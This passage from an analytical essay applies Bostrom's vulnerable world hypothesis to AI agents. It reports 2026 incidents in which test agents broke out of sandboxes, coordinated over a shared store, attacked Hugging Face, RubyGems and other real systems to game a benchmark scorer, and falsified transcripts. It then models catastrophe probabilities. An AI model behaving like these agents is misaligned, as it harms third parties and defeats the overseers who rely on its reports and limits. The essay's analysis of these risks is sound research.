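In September the Institute reported results from a full simulation that put no real outsider at risk. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. Such an attack corrupts software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets lay outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3 per cent of runs. These figures count completed attacks, so they depend on both how often a model tries and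 how often it succeeds. A more capable model would score higher than an older one even if it tried no more often.

### The breach at Hugging Face

The largest case began at OpenAI in early July. The company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack software through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with large enough budgets to run for days, and intended each to work alone in a sandbox cut off from the internet. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI ran them without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review it uses in its products, to measure the models' full capabilities.

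Two staff members of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified weakness and would fail if it used another. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to complete this way because the specified weakness did not let anyone in, which the benchmark's creators had not intended.

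Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some discovered that they could leave each other messages in a software store they all shared. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They divided up the work, and some gave assignments to others. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had left exposed on the internet. The next morning an agent found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in, and about 700 took part in the attack. Early on 12 July most of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

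By then, according to OpenAI, agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also misused an account at another company and broken into a third party's application to use it as a base. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the benchmarks. Separately, on 19 July, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. This set off an alert, which led OpenAI to discover a day later that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

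#### Why they did it

METR thinks the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so an agent could have earned a perfect score by handing in the flag. Fortune (2026), by contrast, described the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for benchmark answers, and Hugging Face's investigators also thought they were after reference solutions.

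On both readings, the agents' aim was to pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This seems right, because the agents had a rule about which weakness to use and spent several days trying to get round it.

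Their reasoning shows they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they judged the research would be useful to all of them and they tended to help their "peers". At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. METR suggests that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions, and one OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained them to collaborate in some situations. But no human gave those instructions, so the attack adds to the number of harmful attempts.

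Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing. Several experiments on the board would almost certainly make the agent that ran them fail its task, and the agents leading the work recruited others that were running out of budget. One agent hesitated because it had a large budget left, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Like members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, these agents were willing to sacrifice their own interests, which their task defined only as passing, but their aim was to cheat on a benchmark.

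#### How many took part, out of how many

The rate of misbehaviour depends on which group of agents we measure it against. The 700 attackers were 58 per cent of the 1,200 agents on the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90 per cent quickly joined. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in all but withheld the exact number. If there were at least 20,000, the attackers made up no more than 3.5 per cent.

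The low figure estimates how often an agent in this experiment took part in the attack, while the high one estimates how often an agent joined once others had made the attack possible. Neither is quite the right number for the argument about additional actors. If agents working together count as one source of attempts, the five days produced roughly one very large attempt on Hugging Face and several smaller ones on other targets.

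### Other companies and ordinary tasks

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and Mythos 5 made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic added a fourth case in September, according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models entered outside organizations' systems during tests.

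These agents were all taking hacking tests, which makes their hacking less surprising, but some of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems while doing office work. OpenAI reports that on 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to get online by attacking the shared software store. A few days later other agents were using the same store to ask one another for missing files, and by 26 May some had reached the internet.

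On 11 May, in the same month, somebody flooded RubyGems, which distributes free software packages for programmers, with malicious packages. RubyGems had to suspend new registrations for several days. In September three researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. Willison (2026) sets out their evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many packages had "oai" in the name or author field, the code looked machine-written, and the packages collected the same sort of files, by similar tricks, as agents that had earlier taken over a German-language wiki. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Willison finds the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing evidence. The names are weaker evidence, because anybody could have typed them. The researchers also counted 49 files that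 the agents had accessed in both cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*.

OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but described their purpose as "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". RubyGems could not determine whether AI agents had made the packages, and found no evidence that attempts to steal users' credentials had worked. The dispute is mostly about how much of the damage OpenAI's agents did and whether to call it an attack. OpenAI may well be right about the agents' purpose, since the packages fetched public documents from the websites of British local councils. But a search for malicious people would miss an agent that disrupts a public service to fetch harmless documents.

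In a case involving a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, an OpenAI agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). Australia has opened a forensic investigation.

In the most recent case, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents an impossible task. It told them to obtain the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems, supposedly from a benchmark run by the research organization Epoch AI, and repeatedly ordered them never to stop or give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' passwords and private evaluation records, and some posed as Epoch AI staff. Epoch AI set up a channel for the agents to contact its employees and a decoy for them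 to query. In three hours the decoy received 36,411 requests, and the agents made more than 200 attempts to reach the records. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents returned to the real one. These details come from andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian retelling of a report by the technology site BleepingComputer, so they deserve some caution. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

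### Careless and hostile operators

In other cases, a human mistake or a human plan contributed more to what happened. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, along with its backups. The agent was doing a routine job and had come across an access key with much wider powers than the job required. It was in ordinary commercial use with the product's usual safeguards on, and the deletion disrupted the company and its customers. The agent had guessed wrongly about what it was deleting. A more limited key, or a rule that a person must approve deletions, would have made the guess harmless.

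Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents their own email accounts, files and long-term memory, and let researchers spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. They documented ten vulnerabilities. For example, agents obeyed people who were not their owners and gave away private information. Some of the harmful intentions came from the researchers, who were playing attackers, but the agents were also poor at judging whose orders to follow. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the results show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

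In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors, had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organizations, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The campaign still did not add to the number of actors Bostrom counts, because the group chose the targets, wanted the break-ins, and would have used an obedient tool in the same way.

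### Sorting the cases

Although the testers at OpenAI and the Institute removed safeguards, their agents count as misaligned rather than jailbroken, because the testers wanted nothing from Hugging Face or the open-source project. The RubyGems agents also count as misaligned, if OpenAI's account of their tasks is accurate. The agents at Trajectory Labs are harder to classify, because the researchers had told them never to give up but had not told them to attack anything.

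| Kind of agent | Case | Setting and safeguards | Number of agents or runs | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking test; internet on, cyber classifiers off | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | None found |
| Misaligned | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hacking test; product safeguards off | About 700 attackers among 1,200 on the board and tens of thousands launched | Servers breached, private data and code taken |
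| Misaligned | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Full simulation; cyber classifiers off | 29.2% of runs (GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3%) | None possible outside the simulation |
| Misaligned | Anthropic's disclosures, 2026 | Misconfigured hacking tests (first three cases) | Four cases; total runs unknown | Outside systems entered; one package ran on 15 systems |
| Misaligned | Australian government server, 2026 | OpenAI test | Unknown | Private files read, files written |
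| Misaligned (extent disputed) | RubyGems, May 2026 | Training on office tasks | Unknown | Registrations suspended for days |
| Misaligned or badly instructed | Epoch AI's website, October 2026 | Deliberately impossible task | About 40 agents | Live site probed |
| Badly instructed, with excessive permissions | PocketOS, April 2026 | Ordinary commercial use | One agent | Live database and backups deleted |
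| Badly instructed or jailbroken | *Agents of Chaos*, 2026 | Two-week trial with researchers as attackers | Ten vulnerabilities | Confined to the trial |
| Jailbroken | GTG-1002, November 2025 | Espionage by a human group | About 30 targets | A small number of organizations breached |

Most of the rows are about misaligned agents, but this is weak evidence of how common each kind of incident is. Developers watch their own tests closely and have recently been under pressure to report what they find, while a small firm whose agent deletes the wrong folder has little reason to tell anyone.

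### From incidents to a rate

Multiplying the Institute's rate of 10 runs in 122, about 8 per cent, by the number of agents at work in the world would give an absurd estimate of how often agents begin harmful attempts. The Institute had switched off the filters, and its sample was small. If the runs had been independent, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly lie between about 5 and 14 per cent. They were not independent, because later agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so the real uncertainty is greater.

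Runs without misbehaviour are also weaker evidence than they look. If an agent misbehaves in a fraction *r* of runs, the probability of no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − *r*) to the power *n*. This falls below 5 per cent only when *n* reaches roughly 3/*r*. The five models that stayed within bounds in the Institute's tests had 44 runs between them, which is compatible with an average misbehaviour rate as high as 7 per cent. The illustration in the first section assumed that one agent in 100,000 attempts something gravely harmful in a year. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000 runs with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to check about 300,000 runs and find no incident in any of them.

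Test conditions differ from ordinary use, mostly in ways that make unprompted behavior like this more likely. The testers removed filters, set very hard tasks, and chose tasks that were about hacking. AISI stresses that the models are not commercially available in the configuration it tested, and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. METR did not study whether OpenAI's usual filters would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but thinks they would likely have blocked many of the steps.

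But impossible tasks are common outside laboratories too. Links are broken, files are missing, and people ask for things that cannot be done. The spreadsheet agent of May 2026 met such an obstacle. Nobody reads the records of most deployed agents, and even the Institute, which had a security team, took three days to notice. A low rate of attempts in ordinary use could therefore go unseen for a long time, so the absence of reports is only mildly reassuring.

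Only a small number of cases have been published in detail, which distorts the picture further. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 cases. As IBTimes UK points out, this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. According to Inc. Russia, prosecutors also say that OpenAI notified dozens of organizations that its agents had gained access to their systems, mostly without publicity. The RubyGems researchers understood that OpenAI had never told the site about its part in the May attack. Willison says OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own records or knew about it and kept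 quiet, and that both would be bad.

The incidents that become public are likely to be the dramatic ones, so a typical incident is probably milder than the Hugging Face breach. But there are certainly more incidents than have been published, because developers have missed some. In late June, for example, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using the software store as a message board, and the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this kind of lapse as the main finding of the company's own report.

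Even a full set of records might mislead. METR found that agents had falsified at least part of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. These falsifications were small and easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, but cleverer ones would be harder to detect. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, read most of them. They warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent's transcript it was reading and may have made the agents' conduct look better than it was.

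METR has proposed a more thorough investigation, according to The Decoder. Outside researchers could run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff, and search the training data to count similar incidents. This would come much closer to establishing a rate, at least for one developer's models in training. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would require records from the companies that deploy agents, which have so far published very little.

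The largest uncertainty is what the agents would attempt. In the misaligned cases whose motive investigators have described, the agents were trying to finish a task or obtain a good score, and none was trying to destroy anything. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would attempt mass killing, but this doesn't justify putting the rate at zero, because an agent that treats other people's property and trust as obstacles might treat a more serious obstacle the same way. This could be tested, but under METR's agreement with OpenAI, the investigators were not to examine whether the agents would have done something more severely harmful in other circumstances. There are now some measurements of how often agents break into systems or deceive people to get a job done, but none of these cases provides a measurement of how often agents would take steps that could kill large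 numbers of people.

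## How more actors change the probability of catastrophe

The third premise is that where a sufficiently dangerous technology exists, more actors make a catastrophe more likely. If actors succeed or fail independently, this follows from elementary probability for any added actor with some chance of success. The size of the increase depends on how many capable actors already exist and how many successes it takes to devastate civilization, so a thousand extra actors can multiply the danger many times in one world and barely change it in another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that failures may become correlated when institutions depend on shared models, so independence is doubtful for AI agents. But assuming independence gives the simplest case and isolates the effect of the number of actors.

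### At least one success

Suppose that N actors each have the same small probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Each fails to cause it with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, which gives the simpler form

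1 − e^(−Np),

where e is about 2.718. The product Np is the expected number of successes, and the probability depends on nothing else. A thousand actors with a one-in-a-million chance each are as dangerous as one actor with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The actors need not be alike either. If their chances differ, the sum of those chances takes the place of Np.

If each actor independently has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 0.1 per cent with a thousand actors, 63 per cent with a million, and 95 per cent with three million. Doubling the number of actors roughly doubles this probability when it is low but has little effect when it is already near 100 per cent, because an extra actor adds only p times the probability that no other actor causes a catastrophe.

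Bostrom compares types of vulnerability and writes that if only one in a million of the actors who could launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, it would not be so alarming for a handful of actors to have the capability. With nine nuclear states, the expected number of strikes would be nine millionths. If everyone alive had the same capability and willingness, the expected number would be about 8,000.

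Even nine may undercount the actors, because a state contains many people. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War the United States delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons several levels down the chain of command, and that still more officers had the physical ability to launch them. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

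Actors can cause a catastrophe without meaning any harm. In what Bostrom calls the *unilateralist's curse*, actors with the same goals judge a case differently because they have seen different evidence or made different mistakes in their reasoning. Suppose that a hundred laboratories independently consider whether to publish a dangerous result, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 87 per cent. Careful, well-meaning AI agents would face the same problem. If a million of them each had to decide whether some irreversible step was safe, a single mistake could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

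### People and agents in one sum

The expected number of capable attempts in a year is the sum of two terms:

people × share willing × share able

\+ runs × chance of a harmful attempt × chance of being able.

A run is one job, done by one or more agents, and "able" means able to complete the attempt. The human term covers everything a person intends, including attacks in which AI does most of the work. The agent term covers only attempts that no human would have made, so no attempt is counted twice.

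AI used as a tool raises the human term by increasing the share of people able to cause a catastrophe, which is the effect Chan and colleagues expect from agents. The size of the increase depends on what the obstacle is. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls that the American bomb designer Ted Taylor thought a crude nuclear device would be simple to make for somebody who already had the plutonium. Where the obstacle is a controlled material, good advice is of limited use, and the share of people able to cause a catastrophe may stay close to zero.

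Multiplying the share of actors who are willing to cause a catastrophe by the share who are able also assumes that willingness and ability are independent. The product is too high if laboratories' staff screening keeps dangerous people away from the means to cause one, and too low if a cult that wants to cause one recruits scientists.

Even if everyone became able to cause a catastrophe, the number of capable human attackers could not exceed the number of people willing to cause one. But the number of AI agent runs can keep growing each year for as long as operators will pay for them, and the number of harmful attempts would grow with it even if the rate per run stayed the same.

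### An invented example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that one person in a million would use some technology to devastate civilization, that 30,000 people are able to use it, and that one success is enough. The 30,000 comes from an estimate, cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, of how many people could create new pathogens, though creating a pathogen is far from enough to devastate civilization. The human term is then 30,000 × one in a million, or 0.03, so the yearly chance of catastrophe from people alone is about 3 per cent.

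Suppose there are also ten billion agent runs a year, that one run in ten million makes an attempt of the relevant kind, and that one attempt in 100,000 is capable of success. Agents then make a thousand attempts a year and the agent term is 0.01, which raises the yearly chance of catastrophe from 3.0 to 3.9 per cent. The table shows the yearly chance at other attempt rates, and when AI tools increase the number of capable people from 30,000 to three million.

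| Attempts per agent run | Agent term | Yearly chance with 30,000 people able | Yearly chance with 3 million people able |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no agents) | 0 | 3.0% | 95.0% |
| One in a billion | 0.0001 | 3.0% | 95.0% |
| One in 10 million | 0.01 | 3.9% | 95.1% |
| One in 100,000 | 1 | 64% | 98% |

AI used as a tool makes the largest difference here. It raises the chance of catastrophe from 3 to 95 per cent without any agent attempting anything on its own initiative, which fits Nielsen's view that the spread of dangerous abilities matters more than AI systems escaping control. Agents make a large difference only at the highest attempt rate and while few people are able to cause a catastrophe.

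The attempt rate is the hardest part of the agent term to estimate. Companies charge for their agents' work, so researchers could estimate the number of runs to within roughly a factor of ten. Ability is harder to estimate, but testers can tell an agent to perform a harmless equivalent of each step and see how far it gets. They can't measure the rate of unprompted attempts by telling an agent to make one. They would have to watch for attempts under conditions close to real use, and ruling out a rate of one in ten million would take about 30 million runs without an attempt.

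The hacking incidents of 2026 cannot be used to estimate how often AI agents would attempt mass killing. Among people, as Bostrom remarks, surely far fewer would use nuclear weapons than would hack maliciously. The true rate for agents might be one in a million runs, which would mean about ten thousand attempts in ten billion runs, or one in a trillion, which would almost certainly mean none.

### One person in a million

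The estimate for humans is only slightly better founded. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no threat of punishment could deter. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000. He observes that civilization could not survive if each of them destroyed a city. He cites no survey or crime statistics for the estimate, and it is hard to imagine a survey that could support it, because these people have never had the means to act.

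His figure covers only willingness. Multiplying it by the 30,000 people in the example who are able gives 0.03 people who are both willing and able, which is roughly why a residual of thousands can exist without anyone noticing. The figure also describes people, whereas agent runs are events, so adding the two requires an assumption about how many members of the residual would act in a given year. The example assumes that all of them would, which probably overstates the human term.

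Bostrom doubts that shrinking this group, the apocalyptic residual, would help much. He thinks halving it would reduce the expected risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by something like 5 or 10 per cent. Where one attacker is enough to cause catastrophe, the residual would have to fall to zero, and he thinks even a requirement of several hundred attackers would be very easy to meet.

### Where the 5 to 10 per cent comes from

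His reason is uncertainty about how destructive a future technology will be. He proposes a prior, which is a distribution of belief before any specific evidence, over the size of the residual that devastation would require. The prior is roughly uniform in log space, so each tenfold range is about equally likely. For example, devastation is about as likely to require one to ten people as ten to a hundred, or a hundred to a thousand.

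Bostrom gives no formula, but one can reconstruct a calculation that produces his numbers. Let K be the number of willing and able actors that devastation requires, spread log-uniformly from 1 to 10^m. Let R be the number of such actors the world contains. Devastation follows if K is no larger than R, which has probability

log10(R) / m

as long as R lies between 1 and 10^m.

Treating R as a sharp threshold is a simplification, because the number of actors who succeed varies by chance, but it is a good approximation when the numbers are large. If devastation requires 100 independent successes, its probability is about 0.04 per cent when 70 successes are expected and 99.7 per cent when 130 are expected.

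Halving R subtracts log10(2), or 0.301, from the top of the fraction. The relative reduction in risk is therefore 0.301 / log10(R), which does not depend on m. If all 8,000 members of the residual are able, log10(R) is 3.90 and the reduction is 7.7 per cent, within Bostrom's range of 5 to 10 per cent. The reduction is 10 per cent for about a thousand actors and 5 per cent for about a million. Removing half of 8,000 people prevents devastation only where it would have required more than 4,000 of them, and under this prior such technologies are a small minority.

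Adding actors raises the risk of catastrophe. Every tenfold increase in their number, R, adds the same amount of probability, 1/m, so the proportional increase is largest where the risk was small to begin with. Raising R from 8,000 to 80,000 increases the risk by about 26 per cent. Raising it from 2 to 200 multiplies the risk by about 7.6, although it adds only 198 actors instead of 72,000.

### Testing the prior

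Bostrom illustrates his prior with a list of five cases. He suggests that if a technology would let an average individual easily kill at least a million people, it may be roughly as likely to let that individual kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. His threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population is now about 1.2 billion deaths. If each attacker kills different people, reaching that threshold would take 1,200, 120, 12, 2 and 1 successful attackers respectively. The table compares these cases with the smooth formula, with m set to 5 so that K ranges from 1 to 100,000.

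| Willing and able actors (R) | Risk on the smooth formula | Risk on the five-case list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 6% | 40% |
| 200 | 46% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 72% | 100% |
| 8,000 | 78% | 100% |
| 80,000 | 98% | 100% |

In all five cases on the list, 8,000 successful attackers are more than enough to cause a catastrophe, so halving their number does not make one less likely. Halving it reduces the probability by 5 to 10 per cent only if we include weaker technologies, with which one person kills fewer than 300,000 people, or assume that most of the 8,000 would fail. Either assumption is reasonable, but the figure depends on making one of them.

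The factor of 7.6 is also sensitive to the model's assumptions. The smooth formula assigns no risk to a world with a single willing and able actor, which cannot be right if some technologies let one person end civilization. On the five-case list, going from 2 actors to 200 only doubles the risk, from 40 to 80 per cent. In both versions, extra actors matter more when there are few to begin with, but how much more depends on the probability that one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe.

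When the expected number of actors is below one, as in the invented example, the smooth formula does not work, and the calculation needs the formula for at least one success. In this range, risk rises almost in proportion to the number of actors. Combined with the five-case list, an expected 0.03 successful actors gives a risk of about 0.6 per cent, and an expected 0.3 gives about 5.9 per cent.

The number of attackers needed to cause devastation may also not be spread evenly over the orders of magnitude. A bomb destroys only what is near it, so devastation by bombs takes a great many attackers, whereas a contagious pathogen spreads by itself and might need only one release. "Moderately easy nukes" and "moderately easy bio-doom" are examples of these two extremes. If future technologies cluster at the extremes, a hundred additional actors could be decisive for a pathogen that almost nobody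 can make, but would hardly matter for a weapon that has to hit thousands of targets.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposes reducing the apocalyptic residual through "antitotalitarian deradicalization and deprogramming", along with a map of technologies showing in advance where the dangerous ones lie. Bostrom finds it hard to imagine reducing the human residual enough without re-engineering human nature worldwide. The smooth formula supports him, since winning over nine-tenths of 8,000 willing and able people would cut the risk by only 26 per cent. But if hardly any willing people are able, winning over half of the willing cuts the human part of the risk nearly in half. Ćirković's proposal, like Bostrom's idea of screening laboratory staff, therefore works best while dangerous skills are still rare. Deradicalization would not change the agent term, but agents are easier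 to change than people in one respect, because a developer can retrain a model and replace every copy.

### The lifetimes of civilizations

Writers on extraterrestrial life have used the same reasoning to address the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that intelligent life is common and the lack of any sign of it. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) argues that every civilization that becomes space-faring will almost immediately use its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and will then destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. Here K equals one and a great many individuals have the means.

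If the danger stays constant from year to year, the formula also gives a civilization's expected lifetime. When E people are able to destroy a civilization and each has a probability q per year of doing so, it lasts 1/(Eq) years on average, and half of all such civilizations are gone after 0.69/(Eq) years. With 30,000 such people and a yearly chance of one in a million each, the average is 33 years and the half-life is 23. After 80 half-lives, roughly one civilization in 10^24 would remain, which would explain a galaxy with almost no signs of other civilizations.

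To explain the Fermi paradox, this argument has to hold for practically every civilization, including any that discovers a good defence or never gives individuals access to the equipment. For a single planet, it is more useful as a warning that small yearly risks accumulate. If the risk stays at 3 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 5 per cent.

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that the rate of catastrophe is low. Nielsen argues that ruin could be easy even though it hasn't happened yet, because nature has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of matter, at random, while somebody who understands the subject can search for the dangerous ones directly. Having survived past technologies is therefore little evidence about the danger of one people might discover next year. Even the past risk of nuclear war is disputed. Bostrom mentions an estimate,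 based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war, but also notes that scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was always very low.

### Do people already suffice?

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still argue that agents barely change the probability of catastrophe. A Type-1 vulnerability is by definition a technology that makes devastation extremely likely even if only people can use it. If "extremely likely" means 99 per cent, agents can add at most one percentage point. If no such technology exists, agents add nothing, because multiplying a risk of zero by more actors still gives zero.

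An agent that could carry out a devastating attack from start to finish would also give that ability to any willing person who could use it, which strengthens the objection. By the time the agent term was large, 8,000 people might already have the means, and a few more attempts by malfunctioning software would make no difference.

That is largely right for capable agents that anyone can buy or download and that obey every order. It is less convincing where malicious people cannot use the agents. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model, which terrorists could not have used. Safeguards can similarly restrict malicious people's use of publicly sold agents. A filter may recognize a request for help with an attack but miss a misaligned agent's harmful plan, because that plan may start from an innocent request. Such filters may still stop part of an agent's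 own plan, as METR thought likely in the Hugging Face case. Even so, the agent term can be larger than the human term in a laboratory, and possibly elsewhere.

#### Near-vulnerabilities

In such cases, agents can turn a near-vulnerability into a real one. In the world where 30,000 people are able to attack, humans alone create a yearly risk of 3 per cent, well short of "extremely likely". Adding agents with the highest attempt rate in the invented example raises that risk to 64 per cent. Or suppose that devastation with some weapon requires a hundred successful attacks, and there are enough willing and able people for about 70. Sixty more successes from agents would take devastation from very improbable to nearly certain. Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" might be such a weapon.

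The saturation objection therefore depends on treating vulnerability as a fixed property of a technology. Nielsen once assumed that the laws of physics and a civilization's existing technology determined whether "recipes for ruin", his term for simple and immensely destructive procedures, were possible. He later decided that this was too simple. For example, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it encounters. Vulnerability also depends on the number and kind of actors. A technology could be harmless enough in a world of people but ruinous in one that also contains billions of agent runs.

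Bostrom's definition would need a small change to cover AI agents, because it attributes the devastation to the apocalyptic residual, which does not include them. It could be extended to any actor who attempts the act, whether through malice or error. More technologies would then count as black balls, and the vulnerable world hypothesis would be more likely to be true.

Bostrom holds that the reason for comprehensive surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticizes his plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote", although a commenter replies that he offers only a conditional reason and discusses the drawbacks. Additional AI agents would strengthen that reason without reducing the drawbacks, and much of the extra danger would come from software, which watching people does little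 to restrain.

Nielsen also describes an opposite view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its extinction nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is now. He sees a continuum of positions between the two. Adding agents changes the probability of catastrophe little at either extreme but matters in between, where people come fairly close to being able to devastate civilization but rarely manage it. Nobody knows how wide that middle range is.

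#### Less time to prepare

Agents can bring a catastrophe forward even if people would eventually cause it by themselves. If humans produce an expected 0.1 successful attacks a year and agents add another 0.1, the average wait for the first success falls from ten years to five. If nobody ever finds a defence, catastrophe is practically certain in the long run with or without agents. But if a defence takes five years to build, the chance that an attack succeeds before it is ready rises from 39 to 63 per cent.

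Bostrom thinks such delays matter. Even a shift of one month could be important, he notes, if a technology carries a significant risk every month until effective defences are in place. He expects a worldwide surveillance system to take many years to build, and thinks disputes over an international agreement could delay it by decades, while the warning time before an attack might be only days. He also remarks that even if devastation could not be avoided, many people would prefer it to come later, perhaps after they and their loved ones have died.

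An early disaster could, however, make later ones less likely. In the easy nukes scenario, Bostrom expects that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If a malfunctioning agent destroyed one city, frightened governments might build defences before the residual could destroy several hundred others. The extra actors would then have raised the chance of a first disaster but lowered the chance of total devastation. This would not help if a single release were enough to kill billions, because any defences built afterwards would come too late. Even after a survivable disaster, the authorities would have to understand what caused it and respond before others imitated it.

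## Agents that share the same errors

The fourth premise is that AI agents' attempts are independent enough for the number of agents to matter. This premise is easiest to test on well-intentioned actors.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people who want a weapon, but also people who want to prepare defences. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. None of the scientists wanted to do harm, and the one who disclosed the discovery had the most favourable estimate of what publication would do.

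The paper turns this into a small model. An act has a true value V\*, which is negative if the act would do more harm than good. Each of N actors could take the act alone. Each one estimates its value as V\* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the error (the probability that the error is below a given size), one actor wrongly takes a harmful act with probability

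p = 1 − F(−V\*).

If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the N actors takes the action is 1 − F(−V\*)^N, which is again the formula for at least one success.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the actors' errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single actor goes ahead only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. In a group of five, all hold back with probability 0.84^5, or 42 per cent, so at least one goes ahead 58 per cent of the time. In a group of twenty, at least one goes ahead 97 per cent of the time.

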